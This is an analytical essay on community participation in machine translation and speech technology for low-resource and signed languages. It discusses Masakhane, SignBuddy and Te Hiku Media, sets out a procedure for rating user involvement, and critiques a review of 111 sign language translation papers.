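Masakhane is an online research community that began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. Its founders wanted to develop machine translation for African languages, which researchers had largely neglected. Luo, for example, had 4.2 million speakers but no Wikipedia articles in May 2020. African researchers were also rare, with only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main NLP conferences in 2018 belonging to African institutions.

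In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) argue that these two shortages are connected. Developing a translation system requires people to write texts, translate them, select the data, build models and evaluate the output. People who select the data without knowing the language cannot tell whether a translation is correct, and evaluators who do not know it have to rely on automatic scores. Masakhane therefore tried to fill all these roles with people who spoke the languages or came from the countries concerned.

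Anyone could join without qualifications, and nobody had a fixed role. Somebody who wanted to translate teaching materials into a local language could follow a tutorial, train a model using free online computing resources, and later advise others on what texts the model needed. The community held weekly video meetings and published the notes for those who missed them. Members voted on the agendas, so they could influence the research questions as well as the answers. Researchers who joined from other continents helped with the technology, and the African members introduced them to the languages and the people who would use the systems.

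Within about a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. It had produced translation benchmarks (baseline results for later researchers to improve on) for over 30 languages, and speakers had evaluated the translations for about a third of those languages. The community released its data, models and code publicly. It later worked on other language tasks, but the 2020 paper is still an unusually detailed account of how such a community can organise itself.

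The author list also reflects its principles. The first author is the symbol ∀, the mathematical sign for "for all", which here represents the whole community. More than 40 named people follow, including employees of Google and Amazon, university researchers, and a staff member at South Africa's parliament. In an earlier paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the community randomised the order of the names to protest against the status researchers attach to name order.

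Masakhane clearly passes the entry test for level 3, if voting counts as a way to reach agreement. The evidence for 4a and 4b is also good, because knowledge went in both directions and people without scientific training became authors. The evidence on members' own experience is thinner. Nekoto and colleagues report that 86.5% of participants in a voluntary survey said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. The earlier paper gives 37 respondents for what appears to be the same survey, so the figure probably represents 32 people. Members who felt neglected may not have answered.

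Masakhane does not reach level 4c because its participation was not broad enough. It recruited through a machine learning school, universities, Twitter and conference workshops, and its members needed an internet connection. A Luo-speaking farmer without a computer might benefit from a translation system but had little chance of hearing about the project.

### SignBuddy: a dictionary that recognises signs

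The project team built SignBuddy, a public tool, to collect test recordings for a new search function in the online dictionary of Flemish Sign Language. The function lets people look up a sign by performing it in front of a webcam. In most sign language dictionaries, users type a word to see the sign. Looking up an unknown sign is much harder, since they can at best choose from lists of handshapes and locations.

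The two partners were the Flemish Sign Language Centre (VGTC), a deaf-led organisation that manages the dictionary, and Ghent University. Vandendriessche, Brosens and colleagues (2026) explain that the goal came from both partners. VGTC knew from regular contact with signers that such a search would be useful, and Ghent judged it technically feasible. They applied for funding together, and VGTC coordinated the project. The project thus avoided a problem that Vandendriessche and colleagues see in several hearing-led projects, including the European SignON and EASIER, which adopted co-creation but struggled to get beyond superficial participation.

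The partners jointly made most decisions about the application, planning and data collection. VGTC took the lead on the interface, which presents all information in both Flemish Sign Language and Dutch. Ghent made the purely technical choices, such as the type of neural network.

The search compares movements. Software in the user's browser finds the positions of the body and hands in each frame, so the video never leaves the computer. A neural network converts these positions into a list of numbers that represents the sign. The system has already done the same for every video in the dictionary, and it shows the entries with the most similar numbers. VGTC can therefore add signs without retraining the network, which matters because the dictionary grew from 10,235 signs in 2023 to 11,248 at the time of the paper. A committee of five signers, one from each Flemish province, meets monthly to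 discuss signs, and about 65 deaf signers answer a daily email about one sign.

#### A threshold set by the deaf partner

VGTC also decided how good the search had to be before it could go into the dictionary, a power that evaluators at level 1 don't have. When someone signs well, the correct sign should appear on the first screen of results in at least two out of three searches, and ideally in more than 70%.

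The threshold was hard to meet. On an early set of ten easy signs, the correct sign was among the first six results in 69.6% of searches of the full dictionary. SignBuddy then collected 1,868 recordings of 377 different signs. On these, the figure fell to 53.4% for people who said they were proficient signers and 41.4% for everyone else.

The partners released the search anyway, after several changes. They had noticed that it worked better when a recording contained more frames, and that slow processing in the browser was dropping frames. The revised version records the whole video before processing it, checks that the user's head and elbows are visible, and shows nine results instead of six. Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that good recordings often exceeded the threshold already. This is plausible, but they infer it from the better part of the old data, and a fresh test with the new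 version would have been more convincing. The deaf-led centre hosts the dictionary and could presumably have refused the release, so there is less reason than in a hearing-led project to suspect that the engineers argued the users out of their criterion.

A more questionable joint decision was to have SignBuddy search only about 1,000 signs at a time during data collection, partly so that people would see more correct results and keep contributing. This raised the success rate on the early test set from 69.6% to 92.3%. It probably helped the project collect data, but it also gave contributors too favourable an impression of the technology, even though the project otherwise took care to explain the limits of AI.

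#### How the project rates

SignBuddy meets the entry test for level 3. Its core team is reasonably balanced, with two deaf or hard-of-hearing researchers and three hearing ones, and all five contributed to the concept and methods. A hearing researcher from Ghent is the first author and wrote the first draft, and the two VGTC researchers are the second and third authors.

Level 4b seems the best fit. The partners had equal status, but the deaf researchers did not carry out every step, because Ghent handled the modelling. The evidence for growth is less clear. VGTC gained a valuable new function for its dictionary, but nothing suggests that its staff learned to build such a system without Ghent. Vandendriessche and colleagues are also describing their own partnership, and researchers rarely report that their own collaboration was unequal. They do admit that the deaf partners consistently did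 the work of building trust and dealing with the community, and they consider this the area where co-creation most easily becomes unequal.

The project also shows that a high level of involvement does not guarantee that users benefit most. Most active users of the dictionary are hearing learners. Searching by sign should make it more useful to deaf people, particularly those who are less confident in Dutch. But they would also need more specialised vocabulary and definitions in Flemish Sign Language. VGTC is working on an explanatory dictionary of this kind.

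### Te Hiku Media: speech recognition for Māori

Te Hiku Media is a charitable media and technology organisation in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990 and is part of a network of tribal radio stations. According to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, it belongs collectively to five iwi, or Māori tribes. One of its main aims is to revitalise the Māori language, te reo Māori.

The station had more than 30 years of recordings, including many of elders, and wanted to transcribe them automatically. According to the IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the station obtained funding for a project called Kōrero Māori and worked with Dragonfly Data Science, a New Zealand technology company, to build a transcription tool. A speech recogniser learns from recordings with matching text, and Te Hiku soon needed more of them than elders alone could provide, so it ran a public campaign.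 NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days, over 2,500 people signed up to read more than 200,000 phrases, which produced over 300 hours of labelled speech.

In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for Papa Reo, a seven-year project to build language tools for Māori and later for other small languages. It was the only project in the funding programme not based at a university. Te Hiku now does its own modelling with NVIDIA's software, and in 2024 nine of the eleven people on its data science project were Indigenous. Because the main results are tools rather than papers, credit takes a different form. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*, which announces a pronunciation app, credits the company's language experts, radio production crew, data scientists, software developers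 and designers.

Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that the speech recogniser is 92% accurate, better than similar attempts by large technology companies. If that figure refers to words, the tool gets about one in twelve wrong, which is good enough for searching an archive but not for publishing unchecked transcripts. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Scoop (2024) that the larger problem with those companies was that they made their tools without proficient Māori speakers. Jones runs a competitor and has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the companies' work belongs near the bottom of the involvement scale, regardless of its quality.

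#### A licence that outlasts the recording session

Te Hiku manages data under a *kaitiakitanga* licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* explains that contributors keep ownership of their data and that the licence prohibits using the tools for purposes such as discrimination and surveillance. According to NVIDIA, the licence ensures that Te Hiku uses the data only for the benefit of Māori people.

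Masakhane chose almost the opposite policy when it released its data to everyone. Open release helps researchers who have little money, and it allowed speakers in many countries to build on each other's work. It also allows a large company to use the data without asking. Te Hiku gives up some of the benefits of sharing to keep a say in how its data is used later. Neither policy affects a project's level, because the involvement scale measures control over decisions within a project and does not separately measure control over the data afterwards.

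The licence leaves some questions about ownership unresolved. In the Spinoff article, the interviewee Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea and argues that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective. A recording of an elder telling a family story may therefore concern many people who never agreed to it. Te Hiku still has to settle such cases, though its tribal ownership gives it a better claim to do so than a university would have.

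| | Masakhane | SignBuddy | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Members, who vote on agendas | VGTC and Ghent together | Te Hiku |
| Who controls the data | Open to everyone | VGTC manages the dictionary; videos stay on users' computers | Contributors keep ownership; Te Hiku applies its licence |
| Who built the models | Speakers, with mentors | Ghent | Te Hiku, at first with Dragonfly |
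| Who received credit | The whole community, then named members | Two deaf or hard-of-hearing and three hearing authors | Te Hiku's staff |
| Best fit on the scale | 4b | 4b | Led by the community |

### When the community leads

Te Hiku is hard to place on the scale because every level describes what researchers do with a community. At Te Hiku, the community's own organisation chose the problem, raised the money and brought in outside engineers.

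The entry test for level 4 requires a balanced team, and a team in which nine out of eleven people are Indigenous is not balanced. Applied literally, the test would give Te Hiku a better rating for replacing some Māori data scientists with outsiders. A sign language project with an entirely deaf team would have the same problem.

Harder and colleagues treated full community control, in their answer for the top rungs of Arnstein's ladder, as a new beginning rather than a further level, and the same applies here. Te Hiku would then be group A and Dragonfly group B, and the scale would measure how much influence Dragonfly had on the transcription tool.

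This answer is logically consistent, and it prevents a project from receiving a top rating simply because the right people are in charge. But the rating is of limited interest. People developed participation scales because powerful institutions tend to ignore those with less power, and few readers will worry about whether a Māori radio station listened enough to a data science company.

The answer also misdescribes how Te Hiku reached its position. Te Hiku started as a radio station with an archive and a transcription problem, and no university had to hand over control. The phrase "new beginning" suggests instead that researchers and a community worked together until the community took over. Te Hiku's independence is still limited because most of the money for Papa Reo comes from a government ministry, which could decide not to renew it after seven years.

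Harder and colleagues' approach is more useful when applied to the easily overlooked relationship between Te Hiku and the people who read phrases aloud. Most of those 2,500 people probably did only data work, which in a university project would suggest level 0. They do not fit level 0 here, because it also requires that nobody on the research team uses the language, and because they kept ownership of their recordings. Many may also belong to the tribes that own Te Hiku. Even so, an organisation can represent a community without consulting each member, and a teenager who read a hundred phrases may have had no more influence on the project than a paid signer in a recording studio.

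A single number would hide these differences, so it is more informative to record that the community leads the project and to rate separately how its organisation treats outside partners and its own contributors. The same method works for SignBuddy, where VGTC and Ghent shared decisions as equals, while most of the people who recorded signs supplied data and answered a few questions about the results.

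## How to rate a project, step by step

Lepp and colleagues advise teams to rate their own projects regularly but do not give a procedure. The seven steps below combine their definitions and entry tests with the stage-by-stage charts of Harder and colleagues. A reviewer can work from published papers, but a team rating its own project will have better evidence, such as meeting minutes and contracts.

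The first step is to decide whether to rate a paper or a whole project, because the results can differ. Lepp and colleagues rated individual papers and placed three by the Irish researcher Sara Morrissey at levels -1b, 0 and 2. A paper about a translation model might not mention the signers who helped to build its dataset two years earlier. Rating a project therefore starts with collecting everything the team has published about it.

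### Step 1: Name groups A and B

Write down who has the power to decide (group A) and who is invited in (group B). Name the people and organisations, since "researchers" and "users" can be too vague to show who is in each group.

The rater sorts people by their power in the project, whatever their hearing status or job title. A deaf professor who leads the project goes in group A, while a deaf annotator on a three-month contract goes in group B, even if the university lists the annotator as a team member. If nobody knows how much say a deaf team member had, the rater lists that person separately and returns to the question at step 5.

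The rater should also record who can sign, because some hearing people sign fluently and some deaf people do not sign at all. Lepp and colleagues acknowledge that the division between signers and non-signers is more relevant. The rater should date the record, because the groups can change. Deaf-blind people took part in the European SignON project, although nobody had defined them as a user group at the start.

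### Step 2: List the stages

For a translation project, the six phases from problem definition to maintenance are a good starting point. A phase needs separate entries if different people made different decisions in it. For example, building a dataset often needs one entry each for choosing the material, recording it and annotating it.

Raters should mark the stages that the project has not reached. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto examined only the first four phases of development in the 111 papers, because the papers did not cover deployment or maintenance. An empty entry for deployment is a serious criticism if the team released an app without consulting anyone, but not if the project ended with a prototype.

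### Step 3: Record people, tasks and decisions

For each stage, record who took part, how many they were, what they did and which decision they could change.

A rater should keep the source's own description of the participants. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto used 24 categories of participants for the 111 papers, keeping similar categories apart because merging them would have lost information. For instance, "deaf and hearing" evaluators may or may not have belonged to the research team. "Expert" is particularly unhelpful because it can mean a deaf signer, an interpreter or a hearing linguist.

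The decision is the most important entry and usually the hardest to fill in. "Could change the order of the signs" describes a decision, while "advised on grammar" describes a task. A list of the people present, which the notes of Lepp and colleagues often give under "depth", doesn't describe a decision either. The entry should identify a plan that changed because group B objected or suggested something else, or be "none known" if there is none.

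Harder and colleagues show what can go wrong without this entry. They chart a proposal by the design writer Stegall for products that would persuade the public to live more sustainably. They rate the planning and making of the products at about -1 or 0, because the designer acts as an expert apart from the public, but they rate the later reflection stage at level 4, because people would learn alongside the designer by using the products. Level 4 makes little sense on a scale of control over decisions, since these people would have no say over the products at any stage.

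### Steps 4 and 5: Apply the entry tests, then check the definition

Step 4 gives a provisional level. Work upwards through these questions:

1. Did signers who represent the intended users take part? If not, the project is at level -1a when its output affects signers directly and at level -1b when it does not.
2. Did they do anything other than data work? If not, it is at level 0.
3. Did they also evaluate the system? If so, it reaches level 1.
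4. Did a national association of the deaf take part as well? If so, it reaches level 2.
5. Did signers take part in decisions, with agreement reached by discussion? If so, it reaches level 3.
6. Is the team balanced between signers and non-signers? If so, it reaches level 4.

Step 5 checks this level against the definition by asking who made the final decisions on major issues:

- Group A alone, with no obligation to listen: level 1 at most.
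- Group A alone, after seriously considering group B's advice: level 2.
- Both groups together: level 3 or higher.

If the two steps disagree, follow the definition and record both results. The entry tests are easier to check, but they are only signs of the relationship the scale is meant to measure. For a team that took advice seriously but only from deaf academics, the record could read "level 2 by definition; association test not met".

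Some projects don't fit the tests neatly. In a German study from 2006, two deaf people judged whether an avatar's signing matched a German sentence. Lepp and colleagues recorded no data work by signers but still put the study at level 1, which fits the definition because the study's researchers had asked for an opinion. A new project may also fail a test only because it has no system to evaluate yet. In that case, the rater writes "not yet due" and goes on to the next question.

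### Step 6: Chart depth, and record breadth and scope separately

Harder and colleagues draw a vertical pole for each stage of a project. The levels run up the pole, with -1 below ground and 4 at the top. Horizontal bars, which they call "skirts", extend from both sides to show the breadth at each level. The poles stand in chronological order, so the chart also shows scope. A second, lower line shows how much of the participation is visible in each stage's output.

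They charted the project in which civil society organisations evaluated their own work. Each organisation chose indicators from a menu and adapted them. The leaders had helped start the project, so every chart begins at level 4, but only leaders were involved at that point.

After that the charts differ. In most organisations, leaders and staff adapted the indicators at level 4, while clients, such as children in environmental clubs, gave their views at level 2. Staff and clients were then fairly deeply involved in the measuring. The organisation that had young people paint each other's hands reached level 4 at this stage, and its leaders, staff and clients all reflected on the results. In the organisation where a few staff just filled in questionnaires, only leaders took part in the planning, and the level then fell to 1.

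No single number describes that last organisation well. Level 4 would overstate the staff's influence, level 1 would leave out the leaders' part in starting the project, and an average of 2.5 would fit neither group. A single number can also mislead in a translation project. If signers and engineers spend a month agreeing on an app for hospital reception desks, the engineers may then build it alone for two years, choosing the vocabulary, the avatar and the release date themselves. The planning may deserve level 3, but a reader who sees only "level 3" will assume that signers had a say in those later choices too.

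It is therefore better to report a level for each stage. If a funder insists on one number, give the level that fits the major decisions and name the weakest stage beside it. When nobody from group B took part in a stage, leave its level blank rather than assigning Level 0, because Level 0 also implies that group A ignored or dismissed group B's interests. That may be unfair if the two groups had agreed to leave the programming to engineers.

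Record breadth in words and numbers, including who was missing. "Two deaf university lecturers, nobody over 60" is more useful than "deaf community". For scope, list the stages the project has reached and mark those in which group B took part.

### Step 7: State the evidence and what is unknown

Give a source for each entry, and distinguish "no" from "not reported". Engineering papers rarely describe at length how a team worked with its participants, so a missing detail is weak evidence that nothing happened. Finish with the question most likely to change the rating and the name of someone who could answer it.

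### A worked case: flight information in Irish Sign Language

*Joining hands* (Morrissey and Way, 2007) describes a system for translating English into Irish Sign Language, intended to make airport announcements accessible to deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Morrissey and Way report involving deaf people in choosing the domain (the subject area of the translations), in the translation work and in the evaluation. It is the only one of the 111 papers in which Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto found users helping to define the problem. They rated it "Level 2?", with the question mark.

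The two researchers form group A. Group B consists of two native signers, the Irish Deaf Society, a Centre for Deaf Studies and some deaf colleagues. The deaf colleagues are hard to place because Lepp and colleagues describe them as part of the team, while Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto class the participants in problem definition as having unclear expertise.

#### Choosing the domain

The researchers had technical reasons for wanting a new domain. They had previously used 561 sentences of Dutch Sign Language from poetry and fables, and the word error rate was 119%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts superfluous words. In the 2006 poster *Experiments in Sign Language Machine Translation Using Examples*, Morrissey blamed the material. A better dataset would have a closed domain, a small vocabulary and plenty of repetition, and might also be of practical use to deaf people. Flight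 information met all these conditions.

The poster does not mention that deaf people had a part in the choice, but Morrissey and Way's later account, *Manual labour* (2013), does: "On consulting with Deaf colleagues, we chose the area of air travel". They explain that airports often announce changes over loudspeakers before showing them on screens, if they show them at all, so deaf passengers can miss a gate change.

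That is a real need, but the dataset did not match it well. Its sentences came from an existing American collection of spoken enquiries, such as "Which are the morning flights?". A passenger might ask this at a ticket desk, whereas a loudspeaker would announce a gate change. Deaf colleagues may have helped to choose air travel as the topic without having any say in which sentences the system would learn from.

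#### Building the dataset

The Irish Deaf Society helped the researchers find the two native signers, who translated the English sentences and advised on grammar. It was unclear whether the project passed the entry test for level 2, because the notes of Lepp and colleagues mention only the Centre for Deaf Studies, which is not an association. The society does qualify, since its *Press Information* describes it as the national representative organisation of deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The project therefore passes the test, although help with recruitment is a rather small contribution.

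The signers also suggested replacing the foreign cities in the data with Irish places. Many Irish towns have their own sign, but a signer has to spell out an unfamiliar foreign city letter by letter, which interrupts the signing if the name is long. The researchers agreed and changed the sentences. This is good evidence that they took advice seriously, though the change took little effort.

The choice of what to annotate was more consequential. Because annotation takes a long time, the researchers labelled only what the hands were doing and left out the face and body, which carry 70% of the information in a signed utterance, according to Morrissey's poster. None of the accounts describes a discussion about this, so the signers may have accepted it as a first step, or nobody may have asked them.

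#### Building and evaluating the system

The university had developed its own translation software, and there is no sign that deaf people took part in adapting it. The first tests on the Irish data translated signing into English because the usual automatic scores do not work on annotated signs. Airports would need the reverse. With 400 annotated sentences, the word error rate fell to 89%, but this did not measure whether a deaf passenger would understand the output.

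The researchers needed signers for that. In 2007 they stressed the importance of native signers as evaluators, and Lepp and colleagues counted the evaluation as part of the project. Morrissey's doctoral thesis, *Data-driven machine translation for sign languages* (2008), includes a manual evaluation of a signing avatar. If this was the first evaluation by signers, the 2007 paper did not pass the level 1 test, but the project passed it a year later.

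#### Level 2 or level 3?

The evidence better supports level 2. The phrase "on consulting with Deaf colleagues, we chose" describes people who ask for advice and then decide, and the researchers already had technical criteria that favoured a domain like air travel. They apparently chose the dataset and the annotation method on their own. The change of place names also fits level 2, because the signers suggested it and the researchers accepted.

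Level 3 is still defensible. Deaf people helped settle the research direction, the most important decision in the project. If the deaf colleagues were full team members, level 2 does not fit, because its definition leaves deaf researchers outside the process. "We chose" might also include them, since academics often use "we" for a larger group than the people named on a paper.

We still need to know who had the final say over the domain. Would the researchers have given up air travel if the deaf colleagues had preferred doctors' appointments? If so, the choice of domain was a joint decision at level 3, and the whole project could plausibly be rated level 3 if the colleagues also had a say in the dataset and the annotation. If not, the project is at level 2. Either researcher or one of the colleagues could probably answer this in a short email.

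The completed form gives level 2 and leaves the question open.

| Entry | Record for this project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Two researchers at Dublin City University | Morrissey and Way, 2007 |
| Group B | Two native signers, Irish Deaf Society, Centre for Deaf Studies | Lepp and colleagues; Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
| Deaf researchers | Deaf colleagues, number and voting power unknown | Lepp and colleagues |
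| Stage: domain | Deaf colleagues advised; may have been able to reject air travel. Level 2 or 3 | Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
| Stage: choice of sentences | No participation known | Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
| Stage: translation and recording | Two signers translated and advised; had place names changed. Level 2 | Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
| Stage: annotation | No participation known; face and body left out | Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
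| Stage: model | No participation known | Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
| Stage: evaluation | Native signers, number unknown; no decision known. Level 1 | Lepp and colleagues; Morrissey, 2008 |
| Stages: deployment and maintenance | Not covered | Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto |
| Entry tests | Levels 1 and 2 passed, if signers did the evaluation; level 3 uncertain; no evidence for level 4 | As above |
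| Definition | Researchers seem to have decided after seriously considering advice: level 2 | Morrissey and Way, 2013 |
| Breadth | Academics, one national association, two native signers; age, region and schooling unknown | As above |
| Scope | Domain, translation and evaluation | Morrissey and Way, 2007 |
| Rating | Level 2, possibly 3; weakest known stages are annotation and model | |
| Question to settle | Could the deaf colleagues have turned down air travel? | Ask the researchers or the colleagues |

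## What ratings of 111 papers found, and how far to trust them

Lepp and colleagues rated 111 papers on sign language machine translation. They put 83 (75%) at level -1 and none at level 3 or 4. Their general finding, that research teams hardly ever reported sharing decisions with signers, is well supported, but many of the individual ratings are not, and the counts for levels 0 and 1 are too unreliable to quote.

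### Choosing the papers

Two reviews from Tilburg University cover the same papers. Lepp and colleagues rated each paper on the involvement scale. *User Involvement in the Research and Development Life Cycle* (Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto, 2025) records the stages at which users took part. Both reviews relied on two surveys of translation technology, from 2023 and 2024, which describe the technical methods in detail but include little about deaf people.

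The surveys yielded 193 papers. Lepp and colleagues dropped 66 after looking at titles, abstracts and participants, and another 16 after reading the remaining 127 in full. A paper had to meet five conditions:

- One of the two surveys mentions it.
- It is open access.
- It focuses on sign language machine translation.
- It deals with at least one signed language.
- It makes clear how far signers were involved.

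Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto did not apply the last condition strictly. They list deaf involvement as "not clear" for one 2011 paper but still include it in the sample, at level -1b. The open access condition may have been a bigger problem. After a reviewer's comment, they concede that the selection left out some work that might have been closer to co-creation.

The papers date from 1989 to 2022, so the ratings don't cover more recent systems. The journal version, *Co-creation for sign language processing and translation technology* (2025), also covers 111 papers. The individual ratings discussed below come from the preprint's appendix, which has a few lines of notes on each paper.

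### Results by level

| Level | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| -1a | 4 | 3.6% |
| -1b | 79 | 71.2% |
| 0 | 13 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 13 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0% |

The table contains no dates, so it can't show a trend. Lepp and colleagues nevertheless take the fall in numbers as the levels rise as a sign that collaboration with signers is increasing. Sorting the papers by year suggests a decrease, if anything. Of the 45 different papers published up to 2012, 13 (29%) are above level -1 and nine (20%) are at level 1 or 2. For the 65 papers published since then, the figures are 15 (23%) and six (9%).

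The differences are small enough to be chance. If the decline is real, a plausible explanation is that public datasets made it easy to publish a better model without meeting a signer. Either way, the sample provides no evidence that involvement was growing.

### Results by stage

Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto checked each paper for user involvement at four stages, which makes 444 combinations of paper and stage. Their counts are clear, but most of the percentages they printed are wrong.

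| Stage | Papers with users | Share of 111 papers | Printed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | 1 | 1% | less than 1% |
| Dataset | 22 | 20% | 5% |
| Model development | 1 | 1% | less than 1% |
| Evaluation | 17 | 15% | 6.9% |
| All four stages | 41 of 444 | 9% of combinations | 11% |

The 5% for datasets seems to come from dividing 22 by 444 instead of 111. No obvious calculation produces 6.9% or 11%. The 11% is the most misleading figure because it is presented as the share of papers that involved users, while 28 of the 111 papers (25%) are rated above level -1 on the scale.

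The counts also depend on a broad definition of "user". The 24 categories of participants in the stage review include interpreters, teachers, linguists and people described only as hearing. The categories for evaluation add up to 15 papers, not 17, so the breakdown has 39 entries in all. Twelve of these do not mention anyone who is deaf, hard of hearing or the child of deaf adults.

The problem is worst in evaluation, where only eight of the 15 entries mention deaf people. Some of the linguists and teachers may be deaf, but deaf people are recorded as evaluating the system in 7% of the 111 papers, about half the share in the table.

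They also report that deaf users took part in developing one model, but do not identify the paper in their discussion.

### Checking the ratings against the entry tests

A 2008 paper by Dreuw and colleagues appears twice in the list, in two citation styles, probably because both surveys included it. This error is harmless, but it means the sample has 110 papers, with 82 at level -1.

#### Signers in papers at level -1

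A paper belongs at level -1b only if no signers took part. Kim and colleagues (2020) worked on Korean Sign Language and, according to the notes, used 16 signers for training and four for testing. The paper was still rated -1b, with a note that no deaf people were involved.

Ko and colleagues also divided their signers between training and testing, but their paper on Korean emergencies was rated level 0. A third paper, by Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), was rated level 1. The rater's notes on it mention recordings of five deaf signers from different regions, and ten signers "for training and testing evaluation". If the ten signers only appear in the training and test videos, they did not evaluate anything. The rater may have confused appearing in a test set with testing a system, which may be why similar work received three different levels.

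The most serious case is a 2002 paper by Marshall and Sáfár on generating signs from English, which is rated level -1b, again with the remark that no deaf people were involved. Yet the notes quote their explanation that deaf informants help to form the first hypotheses and that "more extensive review by deaf users" then guides revision. Unless this was only a plan, deaf people contributed knowledge of the language, judged the output and influenced the next version, so the paper belongs at level 1 at least.

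Reused datasets cause a different problem. Sign Language Transformers is rated level -1b although its dataset contains nine signers. This is defensible, because the signers made their recordings for somebody else and had no contact with the new project. However, the Argentinian corpus of YouTube videos is rated level 0, even though its 103 signers apparently had no contact with the researchers either. Caselli and colleagues distinguish community involvement from scraping, so rating both at level -1b would be more consistent.

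#### Papers at levels 0 and 1

Judging by the notes, only three of the 13 papers at level 1 clearly meet both requirements for that level, data work and system evaluation.

| What the notes record | Papers at level 1 |
|---|---|
| Deaf people did data work and evaluated the system | 3 |
| Deaf people evaluated the system only | 6 |
| Deaf people did data work only | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 |

In one of the evaluation-only papers, from 2006, five profoundly deaf sixth-grade pupils graded how useful a Taiwanese system was as a learning aid. Such papers fit the spirit of level 1, because the researchers asked for opinions. But two other papers are at level 0, which is only for data work, although signers did no data work in either. In one, a Czech project from 2007, two experts evaluated the output. In the other, a Spanish project from 2009, two teachers at a school for interpreters did so, and the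 notes include the question "Level 0? Or level 1?". If none of these four evaluators was deaf, both papers belong at level -1b.

The two data-only papers at level 1 differ in how much users decided. Zhou and colleagues (2021) recorded ten native signers, which is ordinary level 0 data work. The other paper describes Spreadthesign, a multilingual dictionary of signs. Deaf collaborators chose the signs or dialects to include, which is a real decision about the dictionary's content, so level 1 may be too low.

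Level 0 also requires a research team with no signers. Ebling and Huenerfauth's 2015 paper is rated Level 0, although the notes mention deaf team members who worked on translations. A 2022 report by Müller and colleagues on a competition for translation systems is also rated Level 0, but one of its authors is Davy Van Landuyt of the European Union of the Deaf, so the team probably included a signer.

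#### How the notes were made

The depth entry is blank for 18 of the 28 papers above level -1, although the scale mainly measures depth. For all 83 papers at level -1, the entry is "Only (hearing) researchers". Engineers rarely state in a paper whether they can hear, so this must often be an assumption.

The notes on a Spanish paper from 2010 contain the same words, along with the statement that users took part in no stage of the research, although deaf signers tested the system, according to the same notes. The standard text for level -1 was probably put there by mistake. The list of papers in the stage review also contains a mistaken extra entry, which combines the surnames of De Meulder and colleagues with the wrong first names and the title of a different paper.

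Lepp and colleagues do not report how many people rated each paper or how often the raters agreed. The stage review's contribution statement lists Lepp alone under formal analysis and Shterionov under validation. The most useful improvement to the study would be for a second person to re-rate the 28 papers above level -1 and a random sample of the rest, which would take perhaps a week.

Shterionov co-wrote the competition report by Müller and colleagues and one of the two surveys that supplied the papers. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto were among the nine editors of the workshop proceedings that contain their stage review. There is no sign of favouritism in the ratings, since a rater favouring a colleague would be unlikely to choose the level called "neglect".

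### Which findings hold up

The notes support placing about three quarters of the papers at level -1, and that share is fairly stable when some ratings change. Removing the duplicate and moving up the papers by Kim and colleagues and by Marshall and Sáfár leaves 80 of 110 papers at that level, or 73%. If those two papers stay where they are and the Czech, Spanish and Argentinian papers move down, the share is 77%.

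Raters can only see what researchers choose to mention, so three quarters is the share of papers that do not report any involvement of signers. A conference paper has a page limit and may leave out, for example, the deaf colleague who checked the translations. The share of projects that did not involve signers is therefore probably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

The division between levels 0 and 1 is very unstable. A strict reading of the entry test leaves three to five papers at level 1 instead of 13. The division between -1a and -1b is no more reliable. A 2016 paper on Bangla is at -1a, but its notes are identical to those of dozens of papers at -1b. A Malaysian project that tested 100 hearing people is at -1b, though Lepp and colleagues describe the -1a papers as those whose human participants did not represent signers.

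The finding of no joint decisions is much less sensitive to such errors. Counting a signer in a test set as an evaluator can move a paper from level 0 to level 1, but no mistake of this kind can hide a negotiation about a system's purpose. In the notes, only Morrissey and Way's 2007 paper on flight information and the Spreadthesign dictionary are plausible candidates for level 3. Even if both belonged there, only two of the 110 papers would be at that level.

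Researchers may also have left joint decisions out of their papers. This seems less likely for recent papers, since a team that spent months agreeing on its goals with a deaf organisation has good reason to mention it, especially now that funders like co-creation. In 1999 researchers had little to gain from mentioning it, so the lack of any mention in older papers is weaker evidence that no joint decisions were made.

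Lepp and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that the researchers behind the 111 papers were upholding existing power structures and excluding the sign language community. Some may have been, but the ratings come from short notes on what happened, and a paper that never mentions signers contains very little about the researchers' reasons.

### Reviews with different samples

A sample of engineering papers was likely to show little user involvement. For *A Systematic Review of User Studies*, Prietch, Sánchez and Guerrero (2022) searched seven databases and Google Scholar for research on automatic sign language processing. From 2,486 results, they kept only 37 studies, published between 2015 and 2020, that reported findings from user studies, so every paper in their review involved potential users of some kind.

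The 37 studies had 747 participants, about 20 per study. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people were the largest group, with 358 participants in 16 papers, but ten papers did not specify what kind of people took part. Most participants joined at the evaluation stage. The most common method was a questionnaire with a numerical scale, used in 25 papers. Only two papers reported participatory design.

Prietch and colleagues also looked at collaborators, as distinct from test participants. In 13 papers, deaf or hard-of-hearing people worked as sign language experts, consultants or recruiters. No paper had sign language users collaborate throughout the study. Twice as many hearing professionals as deaf ones took part.

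Shared design was rare, at two papers out of 37 (5%), even though the selection favoured papers with users. This is good support for the main finding of the Tilburg reviews. The 5% is not directly comparable with the zero at levels 3 and 4, because a participatory workshop does not guarantee that participants can change anything.

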